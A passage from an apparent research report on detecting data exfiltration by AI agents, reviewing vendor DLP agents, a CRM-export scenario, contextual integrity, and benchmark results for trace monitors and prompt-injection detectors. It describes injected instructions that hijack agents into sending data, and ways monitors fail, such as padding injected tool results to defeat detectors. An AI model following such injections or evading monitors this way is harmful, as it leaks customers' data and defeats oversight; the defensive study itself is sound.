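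The triage agent reads files of up to 2 MB. If an alert involves ten files or more, it summarises the ten that look riskiest. It searches only for the types of sensitive data that the policy names. If another agent has disguised the customer numbers so that the rule misses them, the triage agent may well miss them too.

Administrators can use ordinary language to tell the DLP agent what to prioritise. In Microsoft's example, an administrator asks for tax or finance content with "more than five credit card numbers or SSNs" (US social security numbers). The agent turns this into one logical expression, with no brackets to show how its four tests are grouped: tax content *or* finance content *and* five or more social security numbers *or* five or more card numbers.

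This changes the administrator's request. "More than five" has become "five or more", and if the software applies "and" before "or", as is usual, any document about tax will match, even one with no numbers. Microsoft's setup guide describes a review step in which administrators see the agent's interpretation before saving it, and they should read it carefully then.

According to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents*, the insider-risk agent considers how data moved, how the user communicated, and whether the user's job or employment status has changed. It handles only alerts from active policies. In *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience*, published in February, MSlotwinski (2026) announced extra multi-step reasoning and said that analysts would see a user's role, last working day and earlier alerts.

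In a video demonstration by Microsoft, an agent plans the investigation and assigns tasks to specialised sub-agents, one of which infers the user's intent. The agent reduces a queue of 200 alerts to 40. One alert concerns an engineer who has resigned, archived design files and copied them to removable media. The agent also finds that he has added his personal Gmail account to a SharePoint site, which would let him keep reading its files after he leaves. The site's content had not matched any of the usual rules for sensitive data.

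This last finding goes beyond sorting alerts, because the agent connected the Gmail account to the rest of the engineer's behaviour. But it still depended on an alert about the engineer. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the other 160 alerts were real thefts, so nobody can tell whether the shorter queue was an improvement.

Microsoft says that during the preview, the insider-risk agent analyses the contents of SharePoint files but not of files attached to e-mail or device activity.

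### Netskope's agents

Netskope released its first agent for DLP alerts in March, according to its *AI Security Ops Release Notes Version* (2026). The agent turns the most serious alerts into cases and groups less serious ones into "Views".

Netskope's documentation describes five stages. The agent collects DLP signals from cloud services, web traffic, e-mail and devices, and groups related signals by the user, file, application or device involved. It adds context about each of these, investigates, and gives a verdict with a risk score. An analyst can then stop the sharing, dismiss the activity or escalate the case.

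The added context could help with the CRM transfer. The agent can get an employee's manager, department and hire date from the company directory, and its approval workflow can contact a manager through Slack or e-mail. For the approved handover, asking the manager may be quicker than searching for a ticket. But the agent starts from DLP signals, so like Purview's agent it can't investigate a transfer that no DLP sensor recorded.

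Netskope's insider-threat agent starts with a watchlist of people, which it checks every day, according to a company data sheet (Netskope, 2026). For each person, it combines unusual behaviour, DLP incidents, malware, changes in access and use of applications into one score. If the score is high, an analyst can open a case, which the agent investigates before returning a verdict such as "risk", "inconclusive" or "legitimate".

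Netskope suggests on a product page watching employees who are working out their notice and users with new or privileged access. This could catch the departing employee, even if no DLP rule fired on the transfer. It would be much less useful against prompt injection, where the victim could be any salesperson with an agent.

Netskope's documentation and data sheet conflict on this point. According to the documentation, the agent ranks every user in the tenant and automatically queues investigations for the riskiest. According to the data sheet, it watches only the people on the watchlist and never opens a case by itself. A buyer should find out which is true, because a user's hijacked agent is most likely to belong to someone who isn't on the watchlist.

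Netskope has a third agent that ranks a company's AI users, AI applications and tool servers and investigates the riskiest ones each day. This agent is the closest match to the CRM transfer, but Netskope doesn't explain which records it reads or how it calculates risk.

Netskope's documentation for the three agents gives no error rates. MSP Channel's *Netskope 'revolutionises' security and network operations with AgentSkope* reports that one large customer used the DLP agent to turn millions of alerts into dozens of cases. That saves a great deal of work if the discarded alerts were harmless, but the article doesn't say whether anyone checked a sample of them.

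### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers do not appear to have published tests of these Microsoft and Netskope agents, but several have tested language models on similar work.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on operating system logs from 51 attacks and harmless situations. In one task, the models had to identify which file had left the computer and when. The table shows the results on logs that the researchers made themselves, which contained five thefts. The precision figures are calculated from the counts.

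| Model | Thefts found | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 5 | 4 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 5 | 1 | 50% |

Anand and colleagues calculated GPT-5's false-positive rate as 0.02% by dividing its three false reports by 16,448 log lines. But an analyst reading its eight reports would find three of them wrong.

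GPT-5 was also tested on two more thefts from a public collection of logs, and it found both without a false report. The models did better at exfiltration than at the other tasks. When asked whether sections of harmless logs from that collection showed an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80% of them and GPT-5 flagged 8%. Unusual names and large volumes of activity often misled the models, which is worrying for a company whose agents regularly make large exports.

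Seven thefts are too few for a reliable ranking. The models also received the logs in fixed sections and could not request more, so the test measures how well they interpret evidence but not how well they look for it.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) does test the search. Its agents query 57 log tables from a test company's Microsoft cloud account to answer questions about attacks. Each question gives one piece of evidence, and the agent must find another that connects to it. The best model earned an average reward of 0.606 out of a possible 1. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models using an agent with analysis tools. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Both comparisons predate the strongest current models.

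*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) is the closest test to the CRM transfer. It simulates 51 days at a company with three insider threats. One employee copies files in bulk, compresses them the next day and moves the archive to a cloud drive or removable media the day after. A detector that examines each day separately can't connect the three steps. Flynt helped the models by including a field in the last record that points back to the first day. Real logs are unlikely to have such a field.

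Flynt compared ten models and found that some with equally accurate final verdicts differed about 100-fold in how often they flagged harmless activity during triage. A company that compared only the verdicts would miss this difference and pay for every unnecessary investigation.

In another of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to the employee's account. The better models recognised that the employee was a victim. Others detected the attack but blamed the employee. An investigator could make the same mistake about a salesperson whose agent had obeyed a hidden instruction.

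## How can a detector tell theft from authorised work?

The CRM transfer leaves the same trace whether the explanation is the departing employee's theft, the hidden instruction, the wrong drive or the approved handover. A detector that reads only that trace must either flag the handover or miss the other three. A more capable model would have the same problem, because its input still wouldn't show which case it was.

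Pinjari and Saint-Germain make a similar observation in their paper on DriftNet, the detector they trained on labelled sessions. Forwarding a document can be routine or exfiltration depending on whether the recipient is among the user's known contacts, and the text of the step does not contain that fact. They therefore supply the detector with a contact list. Step $t$ has an outside recipient ($e_t = 1$) under this condition:

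$$e_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some address } m \text{ in the arguments has } m \notin E \text{ and } \operatorname{dom}(m) \notin D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ contains the e-mail addresses of the user and her contacts, and $D$ contains the domains of those addresses (the parts after the @ sign).

Two of the sessions that Pinjari and Saint-Germain published show why this helps. In the banking attack described earlier, the agent reads a fake policy that requires it to send data to a "security audit" address. In a harmless session at an oil company, someone in an e-mail thread asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment. The wording is equally suspicious in both sessions, but the oil company's audit address is on the company's own domain, while the address in the banking attack is on a lookalike domain that nobody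 in the contact list uses.

A contact list is a crude test of authorisation. If one of the user's contacts has a Gmail address, gmail.com is in $D$, so every Gmail address counts as known, including the user's private one. A new contractor counts as an outsider until someone adds them to the list. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not measure how well DriftNet works without a contact list.

### Which records separate the histories

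The table shows how some possible findings would bear on each history. "Against" means the finding is hard, but seldom impossible, to reconcile with that history.

| Finding | Departing employee | Hidden instruction | Wrong drive | Approved handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the list to go to account 5519 | Supports | Against | Against | Supports |
| The user asked only for a summary of one customer | Against | Supports | Against | Against |
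| The user works in sales | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Account 5519 is the user's own | Supports | Against | Supports | Against |
| Account 5519 belongs to the contractor | Against | Against | Against | Supports |
| A ticket approves this list for account 5519 | Against | Against | Against | Supports |
| The user has resigned | Supports | Neutral | Neutral | Supports |
| Account 5519 has received a list every month for a year | Neutral | Against | Neutral | Supports |

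The user's request is the best evidence for narrowing down the explanations. If she told the agent to copy the list to account 5519, no hidden instruction was needed to explain the copy, and the agent didn't choose the drive. But a detector can't use the request to tell theft from an approved handover, because she would ask for the same thing in both cases.

Her role is the easiest item to establish. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design from Amazon's cloud division for a CRM that sales and finance staff both query through one agent. When an employee signs in, the company's identity system adds the employee's department to a token sent with the agent's requests. The database and Salesforce can then refuse to return records that department may not see, whatever the prompt contains. This would stop someone in finance from exporting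 sales contacts, but it would not stop the CRM transfer, because a salesperson is allowed to read the customer list in all four histories.

A resignation is weaker evidence of theft than it seems. It makes theft more likely, but it also makes an approved handover more likely, because companies hand over an employee's accounts when she leaves.

Past transfers can also mislead a detector. A list sent every month for a year suggests a standing arrangement, but it could equally be unnoticed theft. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a system in which one language model judges what other agents share. The judge uses a recipient's history to work out whether a new disclosure, added to the old ones, would reveal too much, but never treats that history as permission.

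### Combining weak findings

Two findings that are weak evidence separately can be strong evidence together. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 sessions leave the same trace as the CRM transfer and an auditor later establishes what happened in each.

| Sessions | Theft | Injection | Mistake | Handover | Share that are theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with this trace | 30 | 10 | 160 | 800 | 3% |
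| User has resigned | 20 | 0 | 4 | 200 | 9% |
| Account is the user's own | 27 | 0 | 160 | 16 | 13% |
| Both | 18 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 69% |

A detector that flagged everyone who had resigned would wrongly suspect theft in ten cases out of eleven, mostly because of handovers. Checking who owns the account removes nearly all of those handovers. If the auditor also reads the requests and keeps only the sessions in which the user named the account herself, this removes the four mistakes, and 18 of the remaining 22 sessions (82%) are theft.

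A missing ticket is stronger evidence of theft when managers file tickets consistently. Suppose they file one for only 60% of handovers. Then 320 of the 800 handovers have no ticket, and only 200 of the 520 sessions without a ticket are unauthorised. If managers file tickets for 99% of handovers, only eight lack one, and 200 of the 208 sessions without a ticket are unauthorised. A company can therefore greatly improve detection, without changing the detector, by requiring written approval for bulk transfers.

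### Contextual integrity

All these findings concern who sends what to whom, and on what terms. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built a theory of privacy on the same questions. She was writing about shopper cards and closed-circuit television, where older theories worked poorly because people were already in public. Under contextual integrity, a transfer of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting where it takes place.

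Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five elements:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality or consent

A judgement requires all five. For example, a landlord may ask a prospective tenant about his income, but a colleague who asks the same question is being rude. The type of information and the subject are the same in both cases, so the recipient's role determines whether the question is appropriate.

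In all four histories of the CRM transfer, the subjects are the customers' contacts, and the information is their contact details and contract values. The sender is formally the same too, because *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats an AI assistant as sending on its user's behalf. On that view, the employee is the sender even when a hidden instruction triggered the transfer. That leaves the recipient and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared, to distinguish theft from authorised work. In the approved handover, the recipient is a contractor working for the company, and the condition is that he uses the list to serve its customers. In the theft, the recipient is the employee herself, and no condition the company accepted covers the transfer.

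Nissenbaum identifies people by the role they are acting in, which explains why the departing employee may read the list at work but may not send it to herself. She reads it as a member of the sales team, but she would receive it on her private drive as someone about to join a competitor.

The theory also explains why an approval should be narrow. Changing any one of the five elements produces a different flow that needs its own justification, a point made in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of AI companies' referrals to the authorities. A ticket for sending customer names to the contractor does not cover sending the customers' contract values, or sending the names to a second contractor.

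Software can apply the five elements before an agent acts. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) makes the agent annotate each planned flow with them, simulate what the recipient could work out from it, and then judge the flow. This is meant to catch flows that contain too much detail, flows that reach too many people (through a calendar entry, say), and flows from which a recipient can deduce a fact the agent left out. Filters that look for sensitive text would struggle to catch the last kind. The method relies on the agent's own annotations, so it could fail if a hijacked agent describes an attacker's drive as a colleague's.

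Someone also has to supply the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), early computer science work took them from legislation and wrote them as logical formulas, while later researchers surveyed people about which flows they found appropriate. A company could start from its own policies and customer contracts. But Nissenbaum allows norms to be implicit and purely local, such as a sales team's understanding that people keep the contacts they brought with them, which software can't look up. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that one request to an agent can set off actions in several services at once, so it may be hard to know in advance which setting's norms apply.

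Contextual integrity is more useful for deciding what to check about a transfer than for deciding whether the transfer is theft. It is a theory of personal information, so it helps little with a stolen merger plan. A transfer can also violate contextual integrity without being exfiltration. For example, if customers gave their details on the understanding that no outside contractor would see them, giving those details to a contractor breaches their privacy even if the company authorised it.

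### What the task needs

An agent can also send the right person too much. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to e-mail an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the transaction log and sends the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure and define it as

$$D_{OE} = \big(D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})\big) \cap D_{total}.$$

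$D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved, $D_{trans}$ is what it sent, $D_{int}$ is what the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is what the sending tool strictly needs for the task. Data is over-exposed if the agent retrieved and sent it, but the user didn't mean to send it and the tool didn't need it. For example, if a user asks for a mailing list of 4,000 names and addresses and the agent also includes the 4,000 contract values, those values are over-exposed.

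AgentRaft tests agents before release. It first maps which of an agent's tools can pass data to one another by comparing their data types, then asking a language model whether each link makes sense. For every chain from a tool that reads data to one that sends it, AgentRaft writes requests that ask for only some of the available fields. It marks the other fields and tracks whether they reach the last tool. If they do, three language models, prompted with rules from European, Californian and Chinese privacy law, vote on whether the task needed those fields.

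Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from an online marketplace to see what agents are used for, then built four agents with 121 functions in total. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and handled simulated data. AgentRaft found 608 chains and tried about five requests on each.

| Unit | Tested | With over-exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of tools | 608 | 347 | 57% |
| Requests | 3,035 | 1,158 | 38% |
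| Data fields sent, in those 1,158 requests only | 2,756 | 1,803 | 65% |

The request figure is the most informative. A chain counts as leaking if even one of its requests leaks, and the 65% covers only requests that leaked, so it does not mean that two thirds of everything agents send is surplus. AgentRaft also wrote its requests so that there was always extra data to leak. Ordinary office requests might produce a much lower rate, but 38% is still high for agents that nobody was attacking.

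On 100 requests to the office agent, each model alone wrongly flagged between 32 and 42 necessary fields, while the three voting together wrongly flagged four. Across all four agents, the vote had a precision of 97.5% and a recall of 98.3%, with people checking the answers. But every request in that sample already involved over-exposure, and 629 of its 961 fields were surplus. The vote wrongly flagged 16 of the 332 necessary fields, or 4.8%. If only 2% of fields were surplus, the same error rates would give a precision of about 29%.

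The abstract reports that AgentRaft outperforms baselines by 87.24%, which matches a percentage-point gap in coverage, not accuracy. After 150 requests, AgentRaft had found 93 of the office agent's 94 leaking chains, while testing with randomly written requests and the same three judges had found 11.

For the CRM transfer, the definition works well against a hidden instruction. If the user asked for a summary of one customer, the other 3,999 records are neither intended nor necessary. It also helps when a handover goes too far, for example if the manager approved 300 accounts and the user asked for those 300, but the agent sent all 4,000. It misses the transfer to the wrong drive, because the agent sent exactly the data the user wanted and the formula has no term for the destination. It also misses the departing employee, because she asked for the whole list, so the whole list is in $D_{int}$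 and nothing counts as over-exposed.

### Products that infer the purpose

Some vendors now offer to work out what the user is trying to achieve and compare the agent's behaviour with it. One is Bedrock Data, a data security company that sells a product called Agent DLP. *Bedrock Data launches AI agent data loss prevention* (Lagonsin, 2026) described the product at its August launch as checking every tool request and response against the customer's policies. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the company has since announced that it also infers the business purpose behind the user's task.

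Bedrock Data says the software checks each action against that purpose and the actions before it, then reviews the whole session. It can alert the security team, mask the sensitive data or block the action. Security teams write the policies in ordinary language. The company claims that this catches actions that are harmless individually but together expose sensitive data, such as an agent collecting a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis at different points in a session.

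These are the vendor's own claims. The announcement quotes satisfied customers, one of them anonymous, but gives no figures for accuracy or false alarms. The design is reasonable. Meta's AlignmentCheck already compares an agent's actions with the user's request, and Bedrock Data's design adds a check against the company's policy. That second check could stop the departing employee, since a rule against sending customer lists to private accounts would block her if the software can identify account 5519 as private. The rule would also block the approved handover unless the software has a record of the approval, and the announcement mentions neither approval tickets nor HR records.

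### When the user lies about the purpose

Anyone who knows that software is inferring her purpose can invent a legitimate one. The departing employee might write, "Copy the customer list to account 5519 so the contractor can take over my accounts on Monday." Because the request matches her behaviour, a model that checks both would detect nothing wrong.

Most methods described so far assume that this case does not arise. Pinjari and Saint-Germain assume that nobody has tampered with the user's instruction and that the attacker works only through what the tools return. AgentRaft uses the user's request to define what is allowed. These assumptions are reasonable for research on prompt injection and accidental leaks, but a company that also worries about theft by its staff can't treat the request as evidence of good faith.

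The best reply to the objection is that an investigator can check the claims behind a plausible purpose. The employee's sentence implies that a contractor exists, that account 5519 is his, that her manager agreed, and that the list contains only her accounts. The investigator can look for the contractor in the supplier records, ask the manager, and compare the 4,000 customers with those assigned to her. If she looks after only 250 of them, her claim about the list is false, even if the rest of her story is true. Any detail she adds to be more convincing gives the investigator something else to check.

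A detector can treat a record as evidence of authorisation only if neither the user nor her agent can write it. The department in Amazon's sign-in token is a good example, since it comes from the company's identity system. A ticket that the user opened and closed on her own is no better evidence than the prompt. If her agent can create tickets, a hidden instruction could make it file an approval and then export the customer records.

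Checking also fails when a real approval was never recorded. If a manager agrees to a handover verbally, there is no ticket, just as there would be none for a theft. The investigator can ask the manager, but that takes time and relies on his memory. It may be just as hard to find out who owns account 5519, because the drive's provider knows who opened it but has no obligation to tell the company.

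A vague approval is worse than a missing one because it gives a thief a real approval to cite. A ticket that reads "share customer data with contractor as needed" fits a theft as well as it fits an authorised handover.

The hardest case is the employee whose records are all in order because she hasn't resigned yet. Suppose that in March her manager lets her keep the list on a private drive during a spring campaign, and in June she accepts a competitor's offer. The request was honest, the ticket was genuine and the transfer was authorised when the agent made it. Neither the trace nor any other record from March could show what she does with the list in June.

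## How many of the alerts would be false, and do detectors work on unfamiliar tools?

The precision formula given earlier comes from counting true and false alerts, and the same count shows that precision depends strongly on how rare theft is.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a company audits $N$ sessions, and a share $\pi$ of them are thefts. A detector with recall $R$ flags $R\pi N$ of the thefts. With a false-positive rate of $F$, it also flags $F(1-\pi)N$ of the harmless sessions. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels out. Dividing the first number by the second gives a form that is easier to work with:

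$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}.$$

The first fraction depends on how common theft is, and the second depends on how well the detector separates thefts from harmless sessions at that company.

For a single trace, the likelihood ratio replaces $R/F$. In the earlier invented scoring example, the CRM transfer was 400 times more likely in a theft than in ordinary work. If 1 session in 1,000 is a theft, the odds that this one is a theft are 400 to 999, a probability of about 29%.

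Counting sessions gives the same answer. Among a million sessions, 1,000 are thefts, and 12% of those, or 120, leave this trace. Of the 999,000 ordinary sessions, 0.03%, or about 300, also leave it. An analyst who opens all 420 will find 120 thefts. The probability that a session with this trace is a theft would be 89% if thefts made up 2% of sessions and 4% if they made up 1 in 10,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. According to the equation, raising recall from 80% to 100% improves the ratio of true to false alerts by only a quarter, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth improves it tenfold.

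If 1 session in 1,000 is a theft and recall is 80%, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.08% for half the alerts to be correct. That is 8 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions. Most test sets are too small to measure a rate that low.

### What published tests leave out

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including those of TraceAegis, DriftNet and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that contained both attacks and harmless samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Six did not test the detector on data from a second source, and the other five did so only partly. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed some evaluations.

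DriftNet's precision depends heavily on the share of sessions that are attacks. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it on sessions of which 45% were attacks, it raised about 763 correct alerts and 14 false ones, for a precision of 98%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 58% if 2% of sessions were attacks and 6% if 0.1% were.

Raising the threshold would hardly reduce the false alarms, because DriftNet gave 12 of the 14 a probability above 0.99. Some came from web sessions in which the agent had a good reason to open an outside site. Others came from coding sessions in which routine work, such as security patches and clean-up commands, resembled what an intruder does after breaking in.

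### When 2% of sessions are attacks

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests of several detectors on AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic sessions used to train DriftNet, and on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. Both include sessions in which an injected instruction hijacked the agent.

Four of the detectors differ mainly in what they read:

- The behaviour detector uses ten features that don't identify the tools, such as the number of steps and the length of the results.
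- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- The text detector uses the words in each step, including any injected instruction.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then ran the detectors at those thresholds on 831 attacked and 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions, and calculated what precision would be if attacks were rarer.

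They also report each detector's AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f(\tau_{\text{attack}}) > f(\tau_{\text{harmless}})) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(f(\tau_{\text{attack}}) = f(\tau_{\text{harmless}})).$$

A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, because each comparison is between one attack and one harmless session.

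| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the combined detector would raise many false alerts. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would find about 15 attacks and flag 188 harmless sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision is about 80% on the test set, where half the sessions were attacks. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%, or one correct alert in 250.

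The text detector's apparent success comes mostly from learning how the data was made. The word "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, presumably because the language model that wrote the sessions followed a different template for each kind. The detector gives that word more weight than any other as a sign that a session is harmless, but real logs would contain the current year whether or not someone was stealing data.

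Although the detector raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would fall to 77% if 2% of sessions were harmful, and to about 16% if 0.1% were.

### Which harmless sessions the test contains

The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Its precision therefore depends heavily on how many hard negatives a company has.

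| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test set | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

A company would probably have a smaller share of hard negatives than the test set. If they made up 5% of the company's harmless sessions, precision would be about 11%, up from 7.6% but still about eight false alerts for each true one.

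Approved handovers would probably be even harder for the detector than AgentDrift's hard negatives. They can leave the same trace as a theft, so the detector might flag nearly all of them.

### Tools the detector has not seen

Companies keep connecting their agents to new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure the effect with tool coverage, the share of calls in the test that go to tools the detector saw in training:

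$$\kappa = \frac{\text{calls to tools seen in training}}{\text{all calls}}.$$

If the detector knows the CRM export and the table converter but not the drive, coverage for the CRM transfer is two thirds.

In one experiment, a growing share of the tool names was hidden at test time and nothing else was changed. When no names were hidden, the sequence detector ranked sessions best, followed by the combined detector and then the behaviour detector. When all the names were hidden, the order was reversed.

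| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 |

The detectors' rankings reversed at around 50% coverage. At 48%, the combined detector scored 0.825, about the same as the behaviour detector, which doesn't use tool names. A company that replaced half its tools could therefore lose the whole benefit of the more elaborate detectors.

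False alarms increased even more. When none of the tools were known, the combined detector flagged 66% of harmless sessions and the sequence detector flagged 74%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 3% of the sequence detector's alerts would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

The detectors do worse on unfamiliar tools mainly because of how they represent them. The sequence detector has a special code for an unknown tool, but every tool in the training data was known, so the network never learned to use the code. The combined detector counts calls to each known tool, so a session with only new tools gets a row of zeros. Few training sessions look like that, and the zeros happen to push the score towards "attack".

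This flaw is easy to fix. The researchers retrained the sequence detector with a random 20% of the tool names replaced by the unknown code. When all the tools were unfamiliar, its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. It performed as well as before on familiar tools. A buyer could ask a vendor whether it trains its detector this way.

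Hiding names is a mild test, because the agent's tasks stay the same. In a harder test, the researchers trained the detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains, such as e-mail and coding, and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. A detector that processes tool names as text has an advantage here, because it can use the meaning of a name like "upload document" even if that tool wasn't in its training data. The researchers' own version of DriftNet's design works this way, and it had an AUROC of at least 0.904 in every domain.

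Its threshold did not carry over as well. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in web sessions, and recall fell to 34.5% in banking. The detector still scored most attacks higher than most harmless sessions, but both groups' scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer separated them well.

A company can reset the threshold without knowing which sessions are attacks, by choosing one that produces the number of alerts it wants. Doing this with 200 sessions from the new domain lowered the combined detector's false-positive rate from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%, but most of its alerts would still be false.

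The behaviour detector's performance is stable partly because it uses a feature that an attacker can change: the average length of the tools' results, which is shorter in AgentDrift's attacked sessions. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected result, the combined detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the sequence detector's from 68% to zero. They did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer injection, but padding a message is easy.

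### From one benchmark to another

A detector trained on one collection of sessions may fail on another even when nobody is trying to evade it. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions from AgentDojo. For comparison, they trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks from that benchmark. The table gives the AUROC on AgentDojo in each case.

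| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| DriftNet's design | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

In the first column, no detector did better than guessing. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The second column shows that the same designs can learn to recognise AgentDojo's attacks, so the failures in the first column come from what the detectors learned from AgentDrift.

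The text detector's success on AgentDojo is also less impressive than it looks, because a static rule that searched for five fixed phrases would do as well. Those phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, agents, attacks and definition of a hijack, and only 7.5% of the tool calls in AgentDojo went to tools that appeared in AgentDrift's training sessions. The experiment can't show which difference hurt the detector's performance most, but it suggests that a company should not expect a detector trained on someone else's sessions to work on the company's own sessions.

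AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, was not trained on either benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.934 with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is strong evidence that comparing actions with the request generalizes to new settings better than learned patterns do. But Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, and may have adjusted the prompt for that benchmark.

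A good ranking did not prevent false alarms. The next table shows results under AlignmentCheck's own rule, which flags a session if the model flags any step.

| Model | Benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
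| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

With Claude on AgentDojo, about one alert in three would be correct, which an analyst could tolerate. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless sessions. The reported range is 20.3% to 59.1%. Some of the false alarms occurred because Claude refused to give a verdict, which the software counts as a flag.

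On AgentDrift, the same model had the worst precision in the table. A newer model therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, at least with this prompt and with Claude at its lowest thinking setting. Llama may have had an unfair advantage there, because a version of Llama 3.3 70B generated the sessions.

The false-alarm rate depends partly on whether alerts on failed attacks count as false. AgentDojo also contains 4,987 sessions in which an attack on the agent failed. AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of these with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. No data left in a failed theft, but a security team would probably want to know that someone had planted an instruction in its CRM.

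### Injection detectors have the same problem

Other detectors look for the injected instruction itself, before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them and also found that success on one benchmark does little to predict success on another.

Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model or an attack, so the results were certain to be harmless. Running the same calls with an attack planted in the data gave the injected results. The detectors had to tell the two apart on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customer service tasks. The third test was BIPIA, a collection of e-mails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught when their thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless inputs.

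| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

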